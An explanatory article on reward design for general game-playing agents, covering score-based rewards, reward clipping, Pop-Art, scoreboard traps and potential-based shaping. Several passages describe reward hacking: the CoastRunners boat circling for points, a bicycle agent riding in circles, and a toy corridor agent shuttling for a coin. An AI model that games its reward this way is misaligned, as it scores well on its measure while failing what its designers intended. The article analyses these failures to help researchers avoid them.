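# Specifying reward functions automatically for general game-playing agents, and how expert-built heuristics narrow play style

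## Rewards, heuristics and what "general" game playing asks for

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. After the agent acts, a rule called the reward function turns what happened into a number, and over many attempts the agent learns to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. Researchers have tested such programs on games since the early days of the field because games are easy to repeat and score.

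For one game, an expert can write a reward function and adjust it until the trained agent plays well. General game playing is harder because one program must play many games, including some its developers have never seen, and nobody may adjust it for each game. No expert is therefore available to write the reward when the agent needs it. Even when an expert is available, the agent tends to learn that expert's idea of good play along with the game.

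### The learning loop

In a simple game, a player moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4, starting on square 2 and stepping left or right each turn. Reaching the exit on square 4 wins the game, and falling into the pit on square 0 loses it. The square where the player stands is the *state*, a step is an *action*, and the *reward* is +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for every other step. The same terms apply to board games. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning for games such as chess and Go, Plaat (2020) treats each position as a state, each move as an action and the result at the end as the reward, normally +1, 0 or −1.

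The agent maximises the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the exit in two steps earns 0.9, and one that takes two extra steps earns 0.9³, or about 0.73. For chess and Go, γ is normally 1, so a late win counts as much as an early one.

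A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always step right". A *value function* estimates the return from each state under a policy. Under "always step right", squares 3, 2 and 1 have values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The Bellman equation relates each state's value to the value of the next state. For a game without chance, it is V(s) = R + γV(s′), where s′ is the state after the move.

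A learning agent starts without these numbers and corrects its guesses as it plays. One standard method, temporal-difference learning, applies this rule after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

α sets the size of the correction. Suppose every guess starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first walk from square 2 to the exit raises V(3) to 0.5 but leaves V(2) at 0, because V(3) was still 0 when the agent stepped onto square 3. On the second walk V(2) rises to 0.225. Each game therefore extends the effect of the exit's reward one square further back. The agent must also keep trying actions that look worse than its current best. A common scheme is to choose the best-looking action nine times in ten and a random one otherwise.

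This all happens quickly in the corridor. Chess has a *sparse* reward: the agent receives nothing until the game ends, and in a long enough game, an agent that starts with random moves may never receive a reward at all. The usual remedy is *reward shaping*, which adds smaller rewards along the way, but someone must then decide what to reward.

### Objective, reward and heuristic

A game-playing program might be said to aim at three things, which are easy to confuse. The *objective* is the condition in the rules that counts as winning, such as checkmate in chess or square 4 in the corridor. The *reward* is the number that training maximises. A *heuristic* scores positions or events as good or bad before the outcome is known. Programs have traditionally used heuristics to look ahead in games too large to search to the end.

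Chess shows how far apart they can be. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, calculated that a typical game allows about 10¹²⁰ lines of play, far too many to examine. A perfect evaluation of a position would need only three values, for won, drawn and lost. Since nobody had one, Shannon offered a crude substitute:

score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

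Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 outweighs everything else combined, so the formula accounts for checkmate. The program looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions where it stops, and works backwards, assuming that White always picks the highest score and Black the lowest. Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as rough estimates. The design has an objective and a heuristic, but it has no reward because it involves no training.

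A learned value function does the same job as Shannon's formula, but the agent works it out from the reward instead of relying on an expert to write it.

Shannon illustrates a heuristic error with an exchange of queens. White has just captured Black's queen, so the heuristic puts White nine points ahead, but Black recaptures on the next move. A program that stops searching mid-exchange misjudges the position, and looking one move further corrects the error. More search repairs many errors of this kind, though not reliably all of them. Plaat points out that repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy scores can magnify the noise, although this seldom happens in practice.

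More computation does not fix a wrong reward. Suppose square 1 of the corridor holds a coin that reappears whenever the player steps off, and the agent receives a reward of 0.2 each time it picks the coin up. An agent that shuttles between squares 2 and 1 earns 0.2 on every other step, for a return of 0.2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.05, while walking to the exit still earns 0.9. The best policy under the written reward therefore never finishes the game, and further training only makes the agent shuttle more reliably. This is called *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the written reward while failing at what its author wanted. An example in chess is an agent that earns points for captures and learns to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

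An agent with a mistaken objective can appear to play expertly while pursuing the wrong result. In one variant of tic-tac-toe, for example, getting three in a row loses the game. An agent that uses the ordinary game's objective will skillfully line up three marks and lose, even though its rewards and values all look healthy.

In practice, designers do not always keep rewards and heuristics separate. If they find the win-or-lose reward too sparse, they may use a heuristic, such as a count of pieces, as a reward during training. Errors in the heuristic that search might have corrected then become part of what the agent maximises.

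### What the agent gets to know

"General" covers several settings, and they differ mostly in how much the agent learns about the game before it has to play.

The most generous setting gives the agent the complete rules in a formal language. The International General Game Playing Competition, which Stanford University's logic group organised from 2005, uses the Game Description Language (GDL). *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (Goldwaser and Thielscher, 2020) describes a GDL file as a logic program that contains both the workings of the game and its payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The agent therefore has its objective and a correct final reward, but it isn't told how good the positions in between are. It also has little time to work this out, as *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (Stephenson, Piette and colleagues, 2019) reports that the description often arrives between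 30 and 120 seconds before play starts.

An agent can learn from the final payoff alone, at least in small games. Goldwaser and Thielscher adapted AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing itself, to start from any GDL file. After 400 practice games of Breakthrough on a six-by-six board, which took just over ten hours, their agent won 49 or 50 of every 50 games against a standard search program. That program plays poorly in games with many possible moves per turn, such as Breakthrough, and the agent's advantage in Connect-4 was smaller.

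GDL defines every part of a game in elementary logic, so even simple games can run to hundreds of lines, and chess takes too much computing time to be playable. Ludii, a system from Maastricht University, builds games from named concepts and needs only a few lines for a board game like Hex. This comparison comes from Stephenson and colleagues, who developed Ludii.

The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) instead hides the rules but gives the agent a simulator. Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues describe the design in *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*. They set the competition up around 30 simple arcade games, ten of which stayed secret until the final ranking. The agent sees a list of the objects on screen, their positions and a numerical code for each type. It has 40 milliseconds to choose an action and can try actions in the simulator first. The framework reports the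 score separately from whether the game is won, lost or still running, and the agent has to find out how the two relate. In *Eggomania*, saving an egg earns 1 point and killing the chicken earns 100. The organisers deliberately kept such lopsided scoring out of the practice games to see whether any entry would discover it. A later track removed the simulator as well.

The Arcade Learning Environment, which runs games for the 1977 Atari 2600 console, provides even less. According to Perez and colleagues, the agent receives the raw screen image and a score counter, and responds with button presses. The score is the only number available as a proxy for the objective, whatever that objective is.

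ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) removes the score and the instructions too. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo and a click. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers list goal-setting among the four abilities the benchmark tests. They also avoided letters, digits and conventions such as green for "go". A level ends when the player meets its hidden condition. The designers deliberately made this reward extremely sparse. They ran random players for a million steps and required that they beat no level after the introductory one.

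According to *Schema* (2026), the benchmark has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. Its scoring divides the number of actions taken by people playing for the first time by the number the agent takes, then squares the result, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person earns a quarter of the credit for that level. Researchers can use the score to rank agents, but it doesn't help an agent that is still looking for the goal.

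Some newer tests fall between these settings. The agent in *VISTA* (2026) is given an objective for each task in two collections of games, GameWorld and AI GameStore, but for ARC-AGI-3 it is essentially told only to finish the game in as few actions as possible. *DiG-bench* (2026) compares play with and without the rules. It also converts five ARC-AGI-3 games into short strings of text, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of these versions without the rules. The text versions were not exact copies, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty comes from reading the grid, and that the missing goal adds less difficulty than the format implies.

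### Why the expert's reward is a problem

Expert knowledge of one game transfers poorly to others. Plaat gives the example of chess code that assigns the queen 900 points, which is useless in checkers because checkers has no queens. The teams behind Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, and Chinook, its counterpart in checkers, spent years refining their evaluation functions. Rewards based on such knowledge have the same weakness. A reward for captures, for example, is useless in Hex, which has no captures. Perez and colleagues thought that an agent that won one single-game competition would probably play at chance level in another, even if the two shared an interface. They based this on their experience as organisers and did not measure it.

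General game-playing agents can still use heuristics. The winners of the GDL competition in 2005 and 2006 extracted generic ones automatically and used them to guide their search. From 2007, though, nearly every winner relied on UCT, which in its basic form judges a new position by playing it out at random and needs no heuristic.

The other problem is that hand-written knowledge can narrow an agent's style of play even when it works. Shannon remarked that altering a few coefficients would change the machine's "style" of play. High values on positional weaknesses produce a positional player, and a more intensive search of forcing moves produces one that plays for combinations, though the rules and objective are the same. Shannon meant this as a convenience, but it also means that whoever sets the weights sets the style, intentionally or not. The effect may be stronger in training, because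 an agent rewarded for one approach gets less practice at the others.

### Play style

Play style is the recognisable pattern in how an agent plays, as distinct from how often it wins. Agents with different styles can have the same win rate. In a strategy game, for example, two agents might each win 60 per cent of their games, one by attacking in the first minutes and the other by building up an economy and attacking late.

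The dissertation *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds the condition that style exists only where there is more than one viable option. The original corridor has a single sensible route, so it leaves almost no room for style. Under this condition, an expert's reward can't be faulted for steering agents away from a losing strategy, but the narrowing matters when the neglected strategy would have worked about as well.

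According to the dissertation, agents trained with the same reward and algorithm can behave differently because of random differences in how training started and ran. Agents with different preferences can also behave alike, for instance when only one move is safe. Comparing one agent per reward function therefore gives little evidence of how the reward affects play style.

Play style is also hard to measure. *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (2024) reviews the measures researchers have tried: counts of kills, deaths and objects in shooting games, numerical summaries of a player's chess moves, and direct comparison of policies. None has become standard, partly because people perceive style differently. Choosing to count kills also relies on an expert's judgement about which differences matter.

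Play style matters to game developers, who learn nothing about the other routes through a new level if their test agent always takes the same one. Stephenson and colleagues expect agents that imitate human play to be much better than merely strong ones at judging whether a game is enjoyable or well balanced for people. Style also matters to anyone who plays with or against the agent, since an opponent with a single plan soon becomes predictable, and a partner whose way of winning nobody else can follow is hard to play with.

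Without expert-built heuristics, an agent may also find strategies that no expert would have thought to reward. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo first learned from expert games, then improved by playing against itself, and it learned its own way of evaluating positions. Go players now study its games for ideas. Several of its moves astonished the commentators, who were the kind of experts needed to write an evaluation by hand, though this does not prove that a hand-written evaluation would have missed those moves.

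## Using the game's own score as the reward

Many games already turn play into a number. If a program can read the score after every step, it can use the change in the score as the reward, and nobody has to write a reward function for that game:

R = score now − score one step ago

If the reward at each step is the change in score, the rewards add up to the final score without discounting, so an agent that maximises its return also maximises its score. The same rule works for any game with a score counter.

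Using the game's own score as the reward doesn't remove expert judgement altogether, because the game's designers decided how many points each event earns with human players in mind. Scores also vary widely in scale between games, many games keep no score that a program can use, and a player can lead on points while heading for a worse result.

### Why Atari agents learned from clipped scores

A player gains or loses one point at a time in Pong, but can earn 1,600 points for eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) reports that the training loss, which measures an agent's prediction errors, can differ by ten orders of magnitude between Atari games and can also change greatly while the agent learns a single game.

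The size of the rewards hardly matters for an agent that keeps its values in a table. In the corridor game, multiplying every reward by 1,000 would multiply every value by 1,000 and leave the best policy unchanged. Agents that learn from screen images instead store their estimates in a neural network, where each correction changes weights that many positions share. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) showed that with ordinary training, doubling the numbers a network must predict quadruples the corrections to its lower layers. A step size α that works in Pong can therefore ruin learning in a game that awards thousands of points, while one small enough for that game would make learning in Pong far too slow.

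DQN, a DeepMind program that learned a varied set of Atari games in 2015, used the same training settings for all of them. To allow this, its developers introduced *reward clipping*, which counts any reward above 1 as 1 and any reward below −1 as −1. Clipping doesn't change Pong, but most Atari games award more than one point at a time. In those games, it changes the goal from scoring as many points as possible to scoring as often as possible.

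Ms. Pac-Man shows the difference. Van Hasselt and colleagues put a pellet at 25 points and a ghost at 100 or more. Suppose the agent has time either to eat eight pellets or to chase down four ghosts:

| | Game points | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eight pellets | 200 | 8 |
| Four ghosts | at least 400 | 4 |

An agent trained on clipped rewards prefers the pellets by two to one, even though the ghosts earn at least twice as many points. A 1,600-point ghost is worth 64 pellets in the game but only one after clipping. The problem also occurs in Bowling, where Dann and Thangarajah (2021) note in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* that a clipped agent gets the same reward for a strike as for knocking over a single pin.

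Clipping is therefore a hand-made heuristic, even though it applies to every game in the same way. It relies on the assumption that frequent scoring in Atari games usually goes with high scoring. This is often true, and clipping remains in use. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, credits clipping with letting researchers use one set of training settings across games, but warns that the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. The Atari agents in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) learn from clipped rewards but are evaluated on their raw scores.

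### Learning from the real points

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed keeping the rewards as they were and changing the units in which the network makes its predictions. Their method, Pop-Art, stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The network's last layer produces a normalised number n = w·h + b, where h is the output of the layers below, and the agent converts it into a value in game points with σn + μ.

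1. The agent computes a target Y, the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of its next action.
2. It updates a running average μ of the targets and a running average ν of their squares, and works out their spread σ:
 μ′ = (1 − β)μ + βY
 ν′ = (1 − β)ν + βY²
 σ′ = √(ν′ − μ′²)
3. It adjusts the last layer so that the new units leave every existing estimate alone:
 w′ = (σ/σ′)w
 b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′
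4. It trains the network towards the normalised target (Y − μ′)/σ′.

Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and β is 0.1, and the network's output for some position is 0.4, which means a value of 12 points. The next target is 110, far larger than usual. The average, μ, rises to 20 and the spread, σ, to about 30.4. If the agent skipped step 3, the old output of 0.4 would now mean about 32 points, and the estimates for all other positions would also shift for no good reason. Step 3 changes the output to about −0.26, which still means 12 points. The target of 110 becomes 90/30.4, or about 2.96, which is small enough for the network to learn from. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that a normalised target can never exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size, which is 3 in this example. With β at 0.0001, the limit is about 100, however large the game's scores are.

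Pop-Art converts every action's value in the same way, so four ghosts are still worth more than eight pellets. The network's corrections also vary much less in size. For 95 per cent of 57 Atari games, their typical size varied by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art.

The change in reward altered how the agents played. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership to reach the next level, while the clipped agent ignored it and shot at anything that moved, which earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this to the discount factor of 0.99, which gave little weight to rewards more than about a dozen seconds away. They measured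 only the scores and described the playing styles in words, but the comparison is fairly clean because both agents played the same games with the same scoring.

Pop-Art matched or beat clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was 0.4 per cent and the mean 34 per cent, so a few large gains account for most of the improvement. Scores rose sharply in Centipede and Gopher and fell substantially in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

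Pop-Art made a larger difference when one network had to learn all 57 games together. Clipping limits the size of each reward but not how often rewards arrive, so a game with frequent rewards can still dominate training over one with rare rewards. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, kept a separate average and spread for each game. On a scale where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is a human player, adding Pop-Art raised the median score from 59.7 to 110.7 per cent with clipped rewards, and from 0.3 to 107.0 per cent with unclipped rewards. The trained policy received no label identifying the game.

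Pop-Art has trouble when rewards grow within a single game. Dann and Thangarajah built a test called Ponglantis, which starts as Pong and switches to the game Atlantis once the agent has scored ten points. Rewards in Atlantis are about 1,000 times larger. As soon as the agent reached Atlantis, the spread σ jumped, the learning signal from Pong shrank to almost nothing, and the agent made no real progress beyond the Pong phase. An alternative, target compression, applies roughly a square root to the predicted values, which turns 25 into about 4 and 1,600 into about 39. It got further in Ponglantis. Dann and Thangarajah report that it had become the usual choice for Atari agents that learn from unclipped rewards. Both methods failed in a version of Pong where each point the agent scored doubled the next reward. Dann and Thangarajah's own method, which splits each reward into small and large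 components and learns them separately, made much more progress in both tests.

Schaul and colleagues instead divided the agent's errors by a scale calculated from the rewards and returns seen so far, so nothing needed manual tuning. They objected to clipping because it can prevent the agent from learning the best policy.

### Replacing the other Atari heuristics

Clipping is one of several settings that researchers have tuned for Atari. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) tested an agent that had to adapt these settings for itself. They replaced clipping with Pop-Art. The agent adjusted its discount factor during training, according to whether a change would have improved its undiscounted return. It learned how long to hold each action, whereas Atari agents normally repeat every action four times. It also learned from the full-size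 colour screen instead of the usual smaller grey version.

On the 57 Atari games, the learned discount factor did slightly better than the tuned one, and a network with memory that read the raw screen also improved results. Learned action lengths did almost as well as the fixed length of four. Clipping, however, kept a significant lead over Pop-Art overall, although Pop-Art did much better in several games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck in poor strategies. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that clipping does more than solve the problem of scale. Counting scoring events also seems to be a good heuristic for many Atari games. Pop-Art had a slight advantage in 2016 with a different learning algorithm, so neither method is clearly better for Atari.

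The adaptive agent's main advantage appeared when the researchers moved both agents, without retuning, to 28 tasks that involve controlling simulated physical systems. It did much better on average, and even beat, on average, an agent that other researchers had tuned for those tasks. This is good evidence that settings tuned for one family of games transfer badly, but it doesn't show much about how harmful clipping is, because rewards in the new tasks already lay between 0 and 1 and clipping left them unchanged. The difference must have come from the other settings or from Pop-Art's rescaling of small rewards.

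### Finding the score in a game's source code

Atari agents get their score from software whose developers worked out how to read it for each game. Most other games have no such software. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated this step for 2,522 browser games from the js13kGames collection. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can read and edit programs, read each game's source code and reported the objective, the controls, how the game starts and ends, and which variable holds the score. It also cited the code where that variable is first set and where it changes. The score had to be a number that the game itself maintains, not a stand-in or a number the agent assembled from other quantities.

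It found no score in 923 games. It rejected the score in another 290, was uncertain about 167 and failed to complete the analysis of 289, which left 853. A stricter filter then applied two sets of conditions. The score had to be one that the coding agent had identified with high confidence, and it had to:

- rise as the player does better;
- change often or continuously;
- depend on what the player does, and not build up simply because time passes;
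- make sense as a series of differences.

The game also had to run on its own. The filter rejected games that had missing or external files or needed a server, camera or microphone, and set aside for review those that needed a gamepad or motion sensor. In total, 395 games passed, about 16 per cent of the collection.

For each of these games, the researchers inserted a single line of code that reports the score to the training program. The player model saw only the screen, which might display a score, and had no access to this number or the source code. Its reward was the change in score while its chosen actions were running. The training program compared each of eight attempts at a game with the others and divided the difference by their spread, so a game that awards thousands of points counted about as much as one that awards single points.

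The training program ignored every fall in the score because it could not distinguish a penalty from a hidden restart, so the model got no direct signal from losing points. In a game that deducts points for collisions, this training would do less to encourage careful play, although the researchers didn't test this.

The player, a small model with about two billion parameters, first learned to imitate a larger model and then trained on the extracted scores. On 31 tasks from GameWorld, a separate collection of games, its average progress towards the goal was 17.7 per cent after imitation and 21.8 per cent after training on scores, about the same as the larger model under the same conditions. The scores were therefore usable, and some of what the model learned carried over to other games. Some of this transfer was between similar games, since both collections contain versions of Snake, Tetris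 and Breakout.

The filter requires a score that changes often, so it selects games where the reward problem is comparatively easy and excludes most games with sparse rewards, where an agent most needs help. The coding agent also judged the quality of each score from the code alone. A score can meet every condition and still encourage bad play.

### A reward that needed an audit

Qiu and colleagues met this problem when they trained the model further on one game, Stack. A block slides back and forth above a tower, and the player presses a key to drop it. Any part that hangs over the edge falls away, which makes the next block smaller. A complete miss ends the game, and the goal is 30 layers. A player who keeps 95 per cent of the block at each drop has only about 21.5 per cent of it left after 30 drops. Counting layers doesn't capture this loss, because a sloppy drop adds a layer just as a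 precise one does. An early reward based on progress up the tower did not improve play in full games.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran this part of the work, and people stepped in only between stages. It built a simulator of the game and designed a reward that depended on q, the fraction of the block that survived the drop:

reward = 0.2 + 0.8q⁴

Failures and missed opportunities brought penalties. Training then compared each attempt with seven others from the same position and reinforced the attempts that did better than the group.

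An audit of all 1,024 attempts found that training had reinforced 115 drops that kept less than half of the block. One of them kept only 0.89 per cent of the block but was strongly reinforced because its reward, about 0.2 under the formula, was still higher than the others in its group. A competent program could complete the tower if it took over before this drop, but reached only two layers when it took over afterwards.

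The *audited reward* in the second run removed this loophole. A drop earned a positive reward only if it kept at least 90 per cent of the block and came within one percentage point of what a reference program achieved. Training also used the reward directly instead of comparing it with the group, so a bad drop no longer counted as good just because others were worse. All 115 earlier mistakes received negative rewards under this rule.

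The agent barely improved. In eight simulated games, the average height was 3.50 layers before this training, 3.75 with the first reward and 4.00 with the audited one. In the original game, the audited reward raised the average from 2.25 to 3.25 layers over four games, and no agent came close to finishing. This was partly because only 76 of the 1,024 attempts in the audited run were precise enough to earn a reward for a drop, so the agent had few good examples to learn from. A hand-written program that saw the same images completed the simulated tower in 14 of 16 games, so the goal was reachable.

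Correcting the reward stopped training from encouraging bad drops, but the agent still did not learn to make good ones. The correction also brought back the game-specific work that automation was supposed to remove, because the audited reward works only for Stack and depends on a reference program that already plays Stack well.

### When a higher score is a worse position

The best-known failure of a game's own score comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way,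 it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

This is the same kind of reward hacking as with the coin in the corridor game. The score works well enough for people, who already know that they are in a race. OpenAI suggested giving agents that missing knowledge through human demonstrations, human feedback, or a "common sense" reward inferred from many similar games. It warned that if driving off the road carries little penalty in most racing games, an agent using the inferred reward might assume the same where the stakes are higher.

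*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a less obvious version of the CoastRunners problem occurs in strategy games. The paper uses the term *scoreboard trap* for a pair of positions where the one with the higher score now leads to the worse result later. A player who spends everything on settlers and libraries, for example, may trail for 50 turns and then pull ahead.

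To find such pairs, the researchers took positions from recorded games and had programs play each one to the end 8 to 100 times, depending on the game. They averaged the results and kept only pairs whose averages clearly differed.

| Game | Number visible during play | Pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | lead in the race to bring pieces home | 8% |
| Catan | public victory points | 14% |
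| Chess | value of the pieces | 16% |
| Hearts | penalty points so far | 18% |
| Freeciv | score | 26% |
| 2048 | score | 31% |
| Go (9×9 board) | area held | 39% |
| Othello | lead in discs | 68% |

In Othello, the player who is ahead loses more often than not. The chess figure roughly measures how often the kind of piece-counting in Shannon's formula picks the wrong side when used alone. These rates depend on who plays the games. For several games, Liu and colleagues used deliberately weak programs that made some random moves, so strong players might produce different rates.

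Most of the study concerns Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build civilisations over many turns. Traps were most common early on, making up 55 per cent of pairs in the first tenth of a 120-turn game and 8 per cent in the last tenth. Differences in map difficulty do not fully explain them. When the researchers compared attempts that began from the same saved game, about a fifth of the pairs were still traps until roughly turn 70. The study measured the outcome in Freeciv by the player's final score, so it tests whether earlier scores predict that score, not whether they predict victory.

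### Training a judge on replayed games

Liu and colleagues then used replays to build a better reward. From each saved position, the game's built-in computer players finished the game eight times, and the average final score became that position's label. The researchers combined these labels with results from the agent's own games to make 10,800 pairs of positions, and trained a language model to predict which position in each pair would end with the higher score. The model's input is a description of each position, including the scores, gold, technologies, cities and units.

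On traps from games it had not seen, the judge chose correctly 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Untrained language models tended to favour the current leader and scored only 26 to 34 per cent. The judge was also right on 87.8 per cent of ordinary pairs, so it had not simply learned to pick the player who was behind. With the score numbers hidden, it was still right on 69 per cent of traps. Under a different set of Freeciv rules, its accuracy on traps dropped to 59 per cent, so much of what it had learned was specific to the rules it trained on.

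The judge compares the current position with four reference positions whose final scores are known. If it predicts that the current position will beat most of them, the position gets a high estimated final score. The agent's reward is the change in this estimate from one decision to the next, plus a correction at the end based on the actual final score.

The researchers trained Freeciv agents in four phases, starting with saved games that had 20 turns left and working back to full games of 120 turns. The table shows the average gain in final score during each phase for three rewards.

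| Turns left | Final score only | Current score | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | **2.72** | 0.62 |
| 40 | **7.11** | 3.68 | 3.61 |
| 80 | 5.04 | 0.83 | **8.94** |
| 120 | 2.87 | **4.87** | 2.77 |

With 80 turns left, when traps were still common, the judge's reward produced by far the largest gain and the current score produced almost none. Near the end of the game, the current score was the best guide. It was also the best of the three over the full game, because the judge's estimates barely distinguished early positions. Between turns 10 and 29, those estimates correlated at only about 0.1 with the final result, against about 0.35 for the current score. The researchers therefore tried rewards that switched to the judge around turn 35, and these gained slightly more over the full game (5.21 and 5.15 points).

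The gains are hard to compare across columns because each agent started a phase with what it had learned in the previous one, so an agent that had already improved a lot may have had less left to gain. The finished agents' scores are a better test, and they differ little. Over full games, the agent trained on the current score averaged 23.29 points, and the one trained only on final scores averaged 23.21. The best agent that used the judge reached 23.35, and the one that relied on the judge throughout reached 21.30. All of them did far better than the untrained model, which scored 7.38.

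Scoreboard traps are thus common in Freeciv, and they delayed learning in the middle of the game, but an agent trained on the plain score still finished level with the best. The judge also requires a game that a program can save and replay thousands of times, computer players good enough to finish those replays sensibly, and a final score that someone is willing to accept as the goal. Many games don't meet these requirements.

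## How an expert's heuristic changes which strategies are learned

When a game's score is missing or misleading, an expert usually rewards the agent for events that tend to come before a win, such as capturing a piece. These rewards can push the agent away from strategies that win more often, even when the expert knows the game well.

### When a bonus changes the best strategy

Suppose a board game has two sound plans. An agent that gathers material wins 60 per cent of its games and captures six more pieces than it loses. An agent that sacrifices pieces for an attack wins 70 per cent but finishes only one piece ahead. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, with no discounting, the expected return is 0.70 for the sacrificial plan and 0.60 for the material plan.

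Now the expert adds a bonus b for every piece captured and subtracts b for every piece lost. The material plan is then worth 0.60 + 6b and the sacrificial plan 0.70 + b.

| Bonus per capture | Material plan | Sacrificial plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | **0.70** |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | **0.71** |
| 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | **0.90** | 0.75 |

When the bonus per capture is above 0.02, the best policy under the written reward is the one that wins less often. Even a bonus of 0.05, at which 20 captures are worth one win, lowers the agent's win rate by ten percentage points.

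The bonus per capture changes which plan is best once it exceeds the difference in win rates divided by the difference in captures, here 0.10 / 5 = 0.02. The closer the two win rates are, the smaller the bonus needed, and if the plans win equally often, any bonus is enough. Heuristics therefore influence play style most when the agent has several plans of similar strength.

A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly, like the coin in the corridor, does more damage. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

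### Shaping that keeps the best strategies

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each position s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives this extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it reaches a position with a higher potential and pays when the potential falls. This is called *potential-based shaping*.

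The proof adds up the extra rewards over a game that passes through positions s₀, s₁, … up to the final position s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. The sum reduces to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the final position has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent cannot influence because s₀ is the starting position. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount. This preserves the policies' order and the gaps between them, so a policy that was nearly the best remains nearly the best.

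In the corridor game, the coin on square 1 gave the agent an incentive to shuttle back and forth, collecting 0.2 each time. If the designer instead gives square 1 a potential of 0.2 and every other square zero, stepping onto it gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. Stepping off gives −0.2, which is discounted to −0.18 because it comes one step later. The round trip therefore adds nothing, and walking to the exit is the best policy again.

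The board game works the same way if the potential is 0.05 times the agent's lead in captures. The agent gains 0.30 during the game on the material plan and 0.05 on the sacrificial plan. It loses the same amount when the game ends and the potential drops to zero, so the totals are still 0.60 and 0.70, as they were without the heuristic.

That final subtraction is easy to leave out. Without it, the agent keeps its 0.30 or 0.05, the totals return to 0.90 and 0.75, and the material plan again has the higher total. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. With γ at 0.9, shaping makes the first ending worth 109 and the second worth 900. The potential must also be zero when training cuts a game short, such as after a fixed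 number of moves, but the same position can keep its usual potential in games that continue past it.

The theorem also requires every game to end eventually if rewards are not discounted. When several agents learn at once, potential-based shaping preserves Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. However, Grześ notes that a non-zero potential at the end of a game can introduce a new equilibrium. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proved that shaping preserves the ranking of behaviours only when the behaviours share the same distribution of starting positions. A designer who compares shaped returns from games that began at different saved positions could therefore rank the behaviours wrongly.

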